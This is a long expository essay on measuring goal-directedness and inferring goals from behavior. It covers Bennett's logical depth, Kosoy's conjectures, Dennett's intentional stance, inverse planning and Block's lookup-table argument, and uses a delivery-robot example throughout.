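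A more recent measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), makes a different assumption about planning. It adapts the maximum causal entropy framework, which researchers use to infer rewards from behavior. Methods of this kind usually assume that agents make mistakes but are more likely to choose better actions. Researchers can use the measure to test a known utility function or a class of them that they choose. It doesn't count a goal's length or the time needed to decode it, so researchers have to exclude contrived goals when they choose the class.

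### Whether a high score determines the goal

Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about how much behavior can reveal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes the natural candidates for a policy's goal to be those that give it the highest score or close to it. For a rock, many unrelated goals might score about equally badly, and the choice among them could depend on the reference machine. Kosoy hopes that the choice of goal becomes stable as the score rises.

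An early conjecture made this precise. Given a goal, a prior and a small tolerance ε, there should be a level of g such that if a policy reaches it for both the original goal and a second one, a policy that is optimal for the second goal loses at most ε by the standard of the original. If so, an observer who inferred the wrong goal from a sufficiently intelligent system could still serve its actual goal almost perfectly. Kosoy later thought the conjecture was false as written, but that some other version might work.

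The 2023 conjecture was that if a policy is exactly optimal for two computable goals under the Solomonoff prior, then near any given history, one goal is just a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This is also false. We can change a goal so that every history after an action the optimal policy never takes has a utility of zero. The action becomes no more attractive, so the same policy remains optimal, but the two goals can now differ on every history that follows the action. For example, a robot that never drives into the river would take the same routes whether or not its goal ranked a damaged parcel above a lost one after such an accident.

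Another reader gave a counterexample in which always taking the same action is optimal for two goals that are not locally equivalent. That policy has a low score because it is so simple, so the example doesn't rule out a version of the conjecture limited to high scores. Kosoy has marked the 2023 conjecture as false but still thinks other versions may hold.

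## Logical depth as a sign that an optimizer produced the behavior

Logical depth depends only on the behavior, whereas Kosoy's definition has to consider every goal a policy might serve in order to score it. Charles Bennett of IBM proposed logical depth in the 1980s as the running time needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. A deep object contains evidence of a long computation. Planning often takes a long computation, so depth might be a sign that an optimizer, a process that searches for good actions, produced the behavior.

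### Bennett's definition

According to the survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett first considered defining an object's depth as the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. That value is unstable, because a program one bit longer may run a billion times faster. The definition in Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* therefore covers all programs that output the object. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. A program is compressible by s bits if a program at least s bits shorter prints it. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of an object, so any explanation that runs in fewer than d steps contains at least s bits of unjustified assumptions.

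In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett states the same idea in terms of probability. If coin tosses supply the program, an object is d-deep with s bits of confidence when less than a fraction 2^−s of the probability of producing it comes from programs that finish within d steps. An observer can then reject a history shorter than d steps, as in a statistical test, because it is less likely than s tails in a row. The two definitions might disagree about an object that has no short, fast program but has many long, fast ones, because the long programs could together have a high probability. Nobody has proved that such objects exist.

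Random and trivial objects are both shallow. A program that contains a random string and prints it is fast and close to the shortest possible. A loop of a few instructions that prints 20,000 zeros is also fast and close to the shortest possible. An object is deep only if its short programs are slow and its fast programs are long and compressible.

### The slow growth law

A fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses random bits can do so only with low probability. Bennett calls this the slow growth law and illustrates it with a flask of sterile nutrient, which would almost certainly stay sterile for a very long time but soon fills with bacteria if someone adds a single one. This rapid growth is consistent with the law because the first bacterium already contains nearly all the depth of the culture.

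The proof combines two programs. Suppose x is shallow, so some program p outputs x in fewer than d steps and is compressible by fewer than s bits. Suppose also that a process with an f-bit program turns x into y in t steps. Running p and then the process outputs y in about d + t steps. If this combined program were compressible by s + f bits plus a small constant, p would be compressible by s bits, because one could print the combined program from its compressed form and cut off the process's part. That contradicts the assumption about p, so y has a program that takes about d + t steps and is compressible by less than s + f bits plus the constant.

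The process therefore has to be short as well as fast, since a long program could contain a deep object and print it. If the process uses random bits, they become part of the combined program. These bits can make the program k bits more compressible only if they happen to form a pattern or match something in the rest of it, which has a probability of about 2^−k. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof of the corresponding law for infinite sequences.

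If a system's behavior is deep, a long computation must have taken place somewhere in its history, unless something extremely improbable happened. We can't tell from the law where that computation took place.

### How deep the robot's routes are

The delivery robot's programs receive the jobs as input, so the relevant measure is depth relative to the jobs. Bennett defines one object as deep relative to a second if all near-shortest programs that compute the first from the second are slow.

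For 1,000 jobs, the table takes 20,000 bits, and printing it takes about 20,000 steps. The 500-bit goal-plus-planner program can compute the routes in the table, so the table can be compressed by about 19,500 bits. That program takes 1,000 × 2^30 steps, or about 2^40, which is about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. If no faster short program exists, the routes are about 2^40 steps deep.

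The figure of 19,500 bits applies only to programs as fast as the table. Other programs fall between the table and the full search. For example, a program could store the first turn of every route and search for the remaining 19, which halves the time and adds 1,000 compressible bits. A program that stores the first ten turns takes 2^30 steps and is compressible by 10,000 bits. The depth is therefore still about 2^40 at a significance of 100 bits, but at most about 2^30 at a significance just above 10,000 bits.

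Now suppose someone finds a 600-bit program that needs only 2^15 steps per job, or about 2^25 in total. This program is compressible by nearly 100 bits, even if nothing in its code looks redundant. A slow program can reconstruct it by computing the routes with the 500-bit program, then trying all 600-bit programs until one prints the same routes within 2^25 steps. (If many do, a few more bits are needed to specify which one.) The depth remains about 2^40 below about 100 bits of significance and falls to about 2^25, or a thirtieth of a second of computing, above that.

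A difference of 100 bits is too small to rely on. Bennett estimates that depth is reasonably robust only for objects longer than a few thousand bits, because programming one simple machine to simulate another can take that many bits. Running times can also differ polynomially between machines. If a second machine needs t² steps where the first needs t, a depth of 2^25 becomes 2^50.

#### Two numbers instead of one

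Levin complexity (Kt) combines time and length into a single number, which is at most 540 bits for these routes. A random string of 531 bits has about the same Kt, since printing it takes roughly 531 steps, which adds 9 bits, even though the string is shallow and the routes are deep. Finding the 600-bit program lowers the routes' depth at significance levels above 100 bits by a factor of about 33,000, but it doesn't change the Kt bound of 540 because the program's Kt total is 625 bits.

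Bennett considers it an advantage that depth sets no exchange rate between the strength of the evidence, s, and the amount of computation it points to, d. This is a disadvantage for goal attribution because depth doesn't rank competing descriptions. It gives a different running time for each significance level, and someone still has to choose the level.

### Two measures from 2026

Buono (2026), in *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions*, proposes a measure of how long it takes to decompress a short description:

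γ(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + c₀ },

where T(p) is the running time of p and c₀ is a fixed constant. Buono presents the measure as new and does not cite Bennett. But Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, give nearly the same formula as one of Bennett's own definitions of depth, with a significance parameter in place of c₀. Fixing the constant hides how much depends on it. For the robot with both planners available, γ is about 2^40 if c₀ is below 100 and about 2^25 if it is above.

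Buono also asserts that γ(x) is at most n plus a constant for every n-bit string, because a program can always contain the string and print it. But that program counts as near-shortest only if the string is almost incompressible. The robot's table, for example, is 19,500 bits too long. The assertion also contradicts Buono's theorem that no polynomial in n bounds γ for all strings. The theorem is correct, because if such a polynomial existed, one could compute K(x) to within c₀ bits by running every program of up to about n bits for that many steps and taking the length of the shortest one that printed x. No algorithm can compute K that accurately.

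*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) extends Bennett's idea from objects to goals. It measures the least work needed to produce any successful response from an input at most a chosen margin longer than the shortest description of such a response. If several routes would satisfy a customer, this measure would count the work needed to compute the easiest one, even if the robot took a deeper one.

### Deep objects without an optimizer

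Many long computations don't search for anything. A program that computes the second million digits of pi, for example, doesn't rank possible digits and choose the best. The digits look random, but a short program can compute them. Bennett knew of no short program that does so quickly, so the digits may be deep, although this is unproved.

Cellular automata, in which cells change color according to a fixed local rule, raise the same problem. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* describes a row of cells whose next color differs from their previous one exactly when two of their four nearest neighbors are black. Starting from a simple pattern, the row's depth increases steadily at first. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) discusses the central column of an automaton, which is presumably deep because computing it for N time steps takes on the order of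 N² operations. For 20,000 steps, that is about 400 million operations, or 2^28.6. The robot's faster planner needs only 2^25 steps for its 20,000 turns. An observer who judged by depth alone would therefore have more reason to suspect an optimizer behind the automaton than behind the robot.

A long history does not by itself make an object deep. The isotopes in an old rock show its age, but a computer could simulate the aging quickly, so the rock is shallow. A fossil is deep because it is implausible without a long evolution. So is the pull-tab of a beer can. Bennett found one outside a conference hotel and thought it had probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. Whether natural selection or the brewery counts as an optimizer is debatable, but the ground does not pursue a goal.

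Like the speed prior, depth doesn't show whether the robot or the depot's computer did the searching. It is also unclear where a history starts, as *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes. A protein's history could start with the beginning of life or of the universe.

### Optimizers with shallow behavior

Some goals are too easy to leave evidence of a long computation. A thermostat needs only one comparison to decide whether to heat. Harder goals also leave no such evidence if the planner is efficient. If each of the robot's routes took only a few hundred steps to find, the whole record would be barely deeper than the table, however complicated the city. If P equals NP, every goal whose plans are easy to check has a polynomial-time planner, so those plans can't be exponentially deep if the planner's code is short enough to count.

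*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) raises the related objection that highly organized objects can have low depth when their organization lies mainly in the length of their description. A robot that follows thousands of unrelated local rules might serve its customers very well, but its shortest program would contain the rules and run fast.

An observer may also have too little data. A 20-bit route can't provide more than about 20 bits of significance, however long the search took. The planner itself isn't deep either if its program is close to the shortest possible. Bennett calls such an object ambitious because running it causes a long computation, but it contains no evidence that anyone has run it. A robot with a powerful planner may therefore be entirely shallow if it has never made a delivery.

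Noise reduces the significance of the evidence. Suppose each turn in the record of 1,000 routes is wrong with probability q. Describing the errors takes about 20,000 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), so the number of bits saved by compressing the record falls from 19,500 to about 19,500 − 20,000 × H(q). With 10 percent of the turns wrong, the saving is about 10,100 bits, which is still overwhelming evidence. With 40 percent wrong, it is only about 80 bits, and with 50 percent wrong, the turns are random and the record can't be compressed.

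Half of a record can be shallow even though the whole is deep. If the depot encrypts the routes by flipping turns according to a random key of the same length, the key and the encrypted routes each look like coin tosses, so each is shallow. Anyone who has both can quickly recover the routes, so together they are as deep as the routes. Similarly, a system's actions can look shallow to an observer who doesn't see the observations the system responds to, even if the two together are deep.

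#### What else an observer would need

To infer a goal from logical depth, an observer needs a candidate goal and evidence that the system would keep serving it under new conditions. Closing a road is a useful test, because a robot that searches will find the next-best route, while a robot with a fixed table will drive to the barrier. The test can still mislead if the depot sends a new table within minutes, since the robot and the depot are then pursuing the goal together.

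Inspecting the software would show whether the robot searches. Finding a planner would be enough to support the claim that a search for short routes explains the robot's behavior, but not to show that the robot has goals of its own by the standard of *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017). The paper argues that observers cannot infer agency from apparently goal-directed behavior, and that a system has goals of its own only if it has an integrated internal structure of causes and effects. Some of the simulated creatures it examines behaved as if they had intentions but did not even qualify as causal units separate from their surroundings.

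### When the short description is hard to find

Depth measures how long it takes to compute an object from a short description of it. Finding a short description from the object can be even harder. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is computationally difficult to find a near-shortest program for it from the object itself. Similarly, an encrypted message may contain enough information to determine the original text, but finding that text could take longer than anyone can wait.

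Behavior can be shallow even when its explanation is hard to find. Many complexity theorists believe that pseudorandom generators exist, meaning programs that quickly expand a short key into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a patrol robot's goal is to visit buildings in the order that such a generator computes from a secret 300-bit key. A short, fast program containing the goal, the generator and the key would produce the robot's route. Observers without the key would see aimless wandering, and finding the key by trial and error could take up to 2^300 attempts. If someone revealed the key, the observers could check the explanation almost at once.

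A failure to find a simple goal is therefore weak evidence that none exists. An observer with unlimited computing power would find the short description, whereas in the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, several goals remain compatible with the policy even for such an observer. Even for the delivery robot, universal search could take about 2^542 steps to find the 500-bit program. In practice, people avoid this search by guessing that a delivery robot wants to deliver things, and testing that guess with the crude planner takes 2^40 steps.

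### Why depth can be proved but shallowness cannot

To prove that an object is d-deep with s bits of significance, one can run every program that might print it in fewer than d steps. There are only finitely many to consider, because a program can't read more than d of its own bits in d steps. For each program that prints the object in that time, one then searches for a second program, at least s bits shorter, that prints the first. If the object is deep, all these searches eventually succeed.

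Proving that an object is shallow requires finding a fast program that produces it and showing that the program cannot be compressed by s bits. As with K, no general method can rule out a shorter program that is very slow. Bennett regards this as a normal condition of science, in which poorly understood phenomena look more random and less deep than they are. The same limit means that nobody can prove from behavior alone that apparently aimless behavior did not result from long planning.

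Depth can be proved in principle, but rarely in practice. A proof for the robot's routes would require running an astronomical number of programs, so the figure of 2^40 depends on the assumption that no faster short program exists. Bennett, however, constructed strings that are certain to be deep. A short program simulates all computations of fewer than 2^N steps and prints the first N-bit string that they produce with a probability below 2^(−N/2). This string is 2^N steps deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence, where c is the length of the program's fixed code. The program searches only for a string that is slow to produce.

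No one has proved that a system with limited memory can generate such depth. The crude planner runs for 2^40 steps with about 100 cells of memory, and a shortcut might exist for every computation of this kind. Ruling that out would require proving that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Estimates for ants, flies and rats

Zenil and colleagues tried to estimate K and logical depth for actual behavior. They reanalyzed three earlier animal experiments, writing the behavior as strings of zeros and ones. For the estimates, they ran about 2.8 trillion Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols. The more often the machines printed a string, the lower its estimated K. They estimated a string's depth as the running time of the smallest machine that printed it, without a significance parameter. They divided longer strings into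 short blocks and combined the values for the blocks.

In the first experiment, scout ants found syrup in a maze with two to six forks, then returned and communicated with a team of foragers. The published data cover 15 patterns of turns, with average communication times between 69 and 220 seconds. Ants took longer to communicate more complex routes. The times had a correlation of 0.82 with estimated K, 0.75 with estimated depth and 0.616 with Shannon entropy, which for these patterns depends only on the proportions of left and right turns.

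However, the result for depth is weak evidence about computation. The depth estimate equals the number of turns for every pattern of up to five turns, and it is 7 for all seven patterns of six turns. It is therefore the same for six right turns in a row, which took 88 seconds to communicate, and for a six-turn route whose only left turn is the third, which took 220 seconds. The estimates of K for these two routes do differ, at 5 and 7 bits.

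The second experiment recorded the turns of 37 tethered fruit flies in a flight simulator for up to 30 minutes. The flies in featureless white surroundings behaved least randomly and had the highest median depth. Zenil and colleagues suggest that these flies were following some strategy, perhaps to find stimuli. The estimates support the idea that a rule generated the turns, but they don't show that an optimizer did, because a cellular automaton also follows a rule.

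In the third experiment, rats chose between two holes and received a reward if a computer program failed to predict their choice. Twelve rats faced each of three programs. The second program predicted slightly better than the first, and the rats' choices were deeper against it. The third predicted much better, and depth fell again, with the rats choosing almost at random. Random choice is a sensible response to a good predictor, so an animal may produce shallow behavior because it is pursuing a reward. But rats that had given up looking for a strategy would also have produced shallow behavior, and the depth estimate can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

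Zenil and colleagues discuss why people judge the coin tosses HHHHHTTTTT to be less likely than HTTHTHHHTT, although each sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In their view, people are responding to the first sequence's lower algorithmic complexity, which would make the judgment less of an error than psychologists had assumed. They report no new data on people.

The ants' patterns are far shorter than the few thousand bits that Bennett considered necessary. The flies and rats produced longer records, but cutting the records into blocks removes most evidence of any computation that spans many choices. The method would cut the delivery robot's 20,000 turns into short, patternless blocks and give about the same result as for coin tosses, even though computing the routes took 2^40 steps.

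## Predicting outcomes instead of actions

A customer who only wants to know whether the parcel will arrive can predict this from the delivery robot's goal without working out its route. Levin complexity counts the computation needed to output the robot's actions, including planning that this customer never has to do.

The customer can skip the planning only by trusting the robot's competence, and that trust is usually based on the robot's record. If the last 1,000 parcels all arrived, the next one probably will too. The record is less useful after a flood has closed most of the bridges. The customer might then have to search for a route to find out whether any is left.

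The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a similar case, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but confidently predicts the arrival, even without knowing where in the city the trip starts. Other shortcuts in prediction rarely give the outcome without also giving the steps. If someone turns a coin over every minute, we can tell at once which side will be up after 100 minutes, and the same rule gives the side for every minute in between. The visitor predicts the arrival by assuming that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the city.

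### Forecasting a chess game

Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a weaker grandmaster. An amateur guessing the next move can only pick the one that looks best, whichever player is moving. The amateur's belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore affects only the predicted result of the game, not the guesses about moves.

Such a forecast takes one line of arithmetic. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, someone whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect a score of

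1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is about 0.91, and nobody has to look at the board to calculate it.

Predicting moves takes far more work than predicting outcomes and succeeds less often. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) trained a neural network on about 6 million moves from games between people. It predicted the next move correctly 42 percent of the time, and adding a search through possible continuations raised this to 44 percent at best. If each prediction independently had a 44 percent chance of being right, a forecaster would get all 40 of a player's moves right less than once in 100 trillion games.

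Part of the difference comes from how much there is to predict. A result is one of three possibilities, so specifying it takes less than 1.6 bits of information. Specifying 40 moves, each chosen from about 30 legal ones, takes nearly 200 bits. A vague forecast often requires little information, whether or not anyone is pursuing a goal.

The goal also provides some information about the moves. Dennett (1981) suggests in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. He later estimated that the intentional stance usually eliminates about 90 percent of the legal moves, which is worth 3.3 bits per move. But an observer has to look ahead to see which moves are sensible, so obtaining these bits takes some computation.

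### What an all-calculating observer would miss

*True Believers* uses prediction to test whether a system has beliefs and desires. Besides the physical and intentional stances, it describes a design stance, which lets us predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. When even the design is too complicated, we can still use the intentional stance and predict the system's behavior from the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. For Dennett, any system whose behavior can be predicted this way reliably and in abundance really has beliefs.

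A lectern fails the test. Someone could explain why it stays put by saying that it wants to be at the center of the civilized world and believes it is there now. But they would have chosen that desire and belief to match what everyone already knew the lectern would do, so the desire is a contrived goal.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this test might depend on the observer's limitations. Suppose Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and therefore the closing value of the Dow Jones index, days in advance. They wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real, objective pattern. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers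 and vocal cords without seeing that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. The Earthling hears a woman answer the telephone and say that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every stage of the drive, including a slowdown five miles away that prevents a collision. The Martian would be baffled that the Earthling could succeed without these calculations.

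The Martians could discover the pattern by brute force, since they could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. They lack a short way to group all the movements that lead to the same result. They don't need one for prediction, but Dennett claims that the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls a pattern real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than listing every element, even if nobody ever finds that description. This criterion counts only length, but Dennett's main example also involves running time. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes step by step, and each cell turns on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbors are on. One can build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. Predicting a move from the rule for single cells would require following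 a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, which is roughly 10^18 updates, or about 30 years at a billion per second. Someone who realizes that the grid is playing chess can look for White's best move instead.

Levin complexity would add only about 60 bits for those 10^18 updates, although the number of updates determines whether anyone could make the prediction in time. For an observer with a deadline, a hard limit on the number of steps describes the situation better than a logarithmic term.

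Shortcuts of this kind also produce errors. In *Real Patterns*, two people bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many mistakes, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer mistakes but takes longer to calculate. Both can get rich, so Dennett regards both patterns as real. Which one is better depends on how serious the errors are and how much effort the calculation takes. A person choosing between a goal and a direct description faces the same tradeoff.

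### Agency that vanishes when the observer can compute more

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, calls this observer-dependent agency "Vingean agency", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An observer sees it in someone too clever to predict. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't tell what she will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He has little reason to keep track of her beliefs separately from his own, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

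Now suppose Bob learns more, or gets a faster computer, until he can work out everything Alice will do. Her Vingean agency disappears, although she hasn't changed. Demski notes that the standard theorems of decision theory start from a complete list of an agent's choices. That is the view of an observer who can already predict everything, so this kind of agency never appears in the theorems.

One reader didn't see a problem. The density of helium explains why a balloon rises, and nobody thinks density is a flawed concept just because an observer who could track every molecule wouldn't need it. Demski replied by comparing agency to entropy, which physicists can't make sense of without referring to someone's uncertainty. A theory of agency may likewise need to include what the observer doesn't know.

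Vanessa Kosoy replied that a definition that counts computation, such as Kosoy's own, already covers this range of cases. The same system can look like an agent when computation is scarce but not when it is abundant. Kosoy also sees more use for beliefs than Demski does, because an observer may have seen evidence that, as far as the observer knows, the agent hasn't seen.

More computation can remove both a system's Vingean agency and its goal's place in the best explanation of its behavior, but the delivery robot loses only its Vingean agency. A clerk who can run 2^20 steps per job can predict the robot's arrival but not its turns. With 2^31 steps, the clerk can predict both, so the robot no longer has any Vingean agency for this observer. But the clerk predicts the turns by running the planner on the goal, and if there are many jobs, the goal and planner together are still a far shorter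 description than the table, so the goal remains part of the best explanation.

#### Relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency depends on much more than the observer's computing power. They start from a common account with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it observes. To apply any of these, they argue, someone first has to make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless some principle excludes such goals as meaningless. These choices make up a reference frame. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work. They suggest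 that predictive usefulness, in Dennett's sense, could guide the choice of frame.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and its path fits all three. Looking inside the system might not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since networks this simple may not store anything like a goal.

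Dennett accepts that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but insists that its success is objective. The same reply applies to much of the frame argument. Once someone has fixed the question, the acceptable error rate and the number of steps available, whether the goal predicts better than the alternatives is a matter of fact. But the mouse's three goals may predict equally well in every situation the observer can test, in which case the observer can't use predictive success to choose among them.

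Philosophers also disagree about what follows from a successful prediction. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents to be good evidence that they are agents. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behavior alone is circular, because mimicry would pass the test. It favors examining the mechanisms that produce the behavior.

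### A ball in a bowl

A ball rolling into a bumpy bowl will end up at the bottom. Predicting this takes far less computation than calculating every bounce on the way, but the ball isn't trying to get anywhere. Several readers raised this objection to Yudkowsky, using a pinball machine as the example. It shows that a system isn't necessarily an optimizer just because its outcome takes much less computation to predict than its path.

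The ball would reach the bottom whichever way it bounced, while a robot that turned at random would find the shortest route about once in a million tries. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a case similar to the ball's, in which a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it runs, so random behavior does as well as optimal behavior. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives zero to any system that can't affect its supposed goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this covers the mouse depends on how one writes down the problem. The ball raises the same difficulty. A ball at the bottom of the bowl is remarkable compared with a ball in a random position, but not if we keep gravity and the bowl as they are and vary only the bounces. To make the comparison, we have to decide which events count as the system's own actions.

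Another possible requirement is that the system recover from obstacles. The ball passes an easy version of this test, since it rolls back down after a push. But a low ridge across the slope can trap it for good, because it can't climb a little to descend further later. A robot that meets a barrier can drive away from the address for several blocks and still deliver the parcel.

Recovery matters more when the obstacles are varied, because varied obstacles can lengthen a direct description of the behavior without lengthening the description of the goal. Road closures lengthen a table of the robot's responses, just as new jobs do, if each closure requires a detour that doesn't follow from a simpler rule. But a thousand different pushes add nothing to the direct description of the ball, because "roll downhill" covers its response to all of them.

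A thermostat falls between the ball and the robot. It keeps a room at 20 degrees as the weather and the number of people present change, and predicting when it will switch on requires predicting those changes too. But it can't close an open window when the heater can't make up for the lost heat, and its goal is hardly shorter to describe than the simple rule it follows. The computation an observer saves by predicting the outcome therefore counts for much in favor of a goal only when the direct description is also long.

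### Finding a plan and checking one

An observer who has already seen the actions can often test a goal without planning. Suppose a clerk has a record of the robot's 20 turns. The clerk can follow them on the map to check whether they lead to the address, which takes about 2^10 steps, a millionth of what the crude planner needs to find the route. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can see that the final position is checkmate, even if they could never have found the moves that led to it.

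The clerk's check takes so little computation only because the goal comes with a simple test of success. Checking that the robot took the shortest route is harder, because the clerk must rule out any shorter one. By brute force, that takes 2^30 steps, the same as planning from scratch. Likewise, it is harder to check that a chess player made the best move than to check that the move eventually led to a win.

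The clerk could avoid some of this work by comparing the robot's route with a sample of 1,000 others to the same address, which takes about 2^20 steps if the alternatives are easy to generate. A robot that picked among such routes at random would choose one shorter than all 1,000 on about one job in a thousand, and would do so on ten jobs in a row about once in 10^30 attempts. Ten such results in a row would be strong evidence that something had selected the routes for being short. They wouldn't prove that the routes were the shortest possible, or show whether the goal was to save distance or fuel.

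Tests like these can also fail to distinguish between goals that call for the same actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which behavior can identify a goal in principle. The observer must see everything and be able to design new environments for the agent, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally in all of them.

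### Inferring goals by inverting a planner

An observer who doesn't know which goal to test can use inverse planning, which runs a planner for each candidate goal and gives more probability to the goals whose plans better match the observed actions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) gives the computation required as G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B the computation allowed for planning at each time step and T the number of time steps. If the robot could be going to any of 1,000 addresses and the observer reran the robot's crude planner for each address at each of 20 junctions, inferring the destination would take about 2 × 10^13 steps, or about six hours at a billion steps per second. Planning a single route would take about one second.

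Earlier methods had to solve the planning problem for every goal before the first observation. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) avoided most of this computation by assuming that the agent plans only a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their program keeps several hypotheses for each goal, each with a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, and it drops hypotheses that predict badly.

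In one test, an agent had to collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. The program needed 3.3 seconds to start and 0.7 seconds for each further observation, and it identified the right gem 74 percent of the time. The standard method needed 3,326 seconds to start and did no better than guessing, because its calculation hadn't converged. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, however, solving everything in advance was faster, and by the last quarter of the trip it was also more accurate. Planning along with the agent helps mainly when the complete problem is too large to solve.

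Because the program models the agent's planning as limited, it can also recognize a goal that the agent fails to reach. In one run, the agent used its only key on the nearest door and could no longer reach the blue gem. The program still inferred that the blue gem was the agent's goal, whereas an observer who assumed perfect planning would have to reject that goal. In a pilot study with eight people, the program's estimates correlated with human judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method.

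The results depend on whether the assumed planner resembles the real one. In a task where the agent stacks letter blocks to spell a word, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent when the agent used a much cruder way of estimating its distance from the goal. The tests also involved at most 20 goals, which the researchers had listed in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* removes the need for a list by generating possible goals from the observed actions. When someone puts the letter i on top of n, for example, the program proposes "pink" and then tests it.

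#### Inferring how much the agent computed

An agent's planning budget can change which goal its actions seem to reveal. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue one when the orange one is hard to find. An observer who ignores the difficulty of the search would conclude that the agent's preferences had changed. Jacob and colleagues therefore infer the budget together with the goal. This takes little extra computation if the planner is an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any point and return its best answer so far. A single run up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

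They tested this in a maze with five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead. Their model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a model that explained mistakes as random errors. But the test conditions were ideal, because the data came from the same kind of planner that the model assumed.

In the chess games, the goal of winning was known, so the model had to infer only the budget from the moves. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available per move, as one would expect if they reflected actual thinking. However, they directly measure how much search it takes to reproduce the moves, so a player who had memorized strong moves would get a high budget while computing almost nothing.

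## Lookup tables that copy an intelligent system

A chess program that stored the right reply to every position would play as well as the program that had worked those replies out, while computing almost nothing during the game. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used such a machine to argue that behavior alone can't show whether a system is intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His target was the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

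### Block's machine

Block first improves the test so that the result no longer depends on how gullible the judge is. Under the improved definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This includes remarks that nobody ever makes, so the definition concerns the system's whole policy.

People can type only finitely many strings in an hour, so there are only finitely many one-hour conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. A large and clever team could in principle list them all. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

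A very simple machine can then use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its next sentence. After each further remark, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far. In another version, the machine stores a branching tree with a single reply to each possible remark.

Such a machine responds sensibly to anything for an hour, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because somebody on the team thought of every pun it makes. If Block is right, the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on the processing that produces the responses. This conclusion rules out one kind of processing but doesn't specify which kind a system needs, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently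 from ours could still be intelligent.

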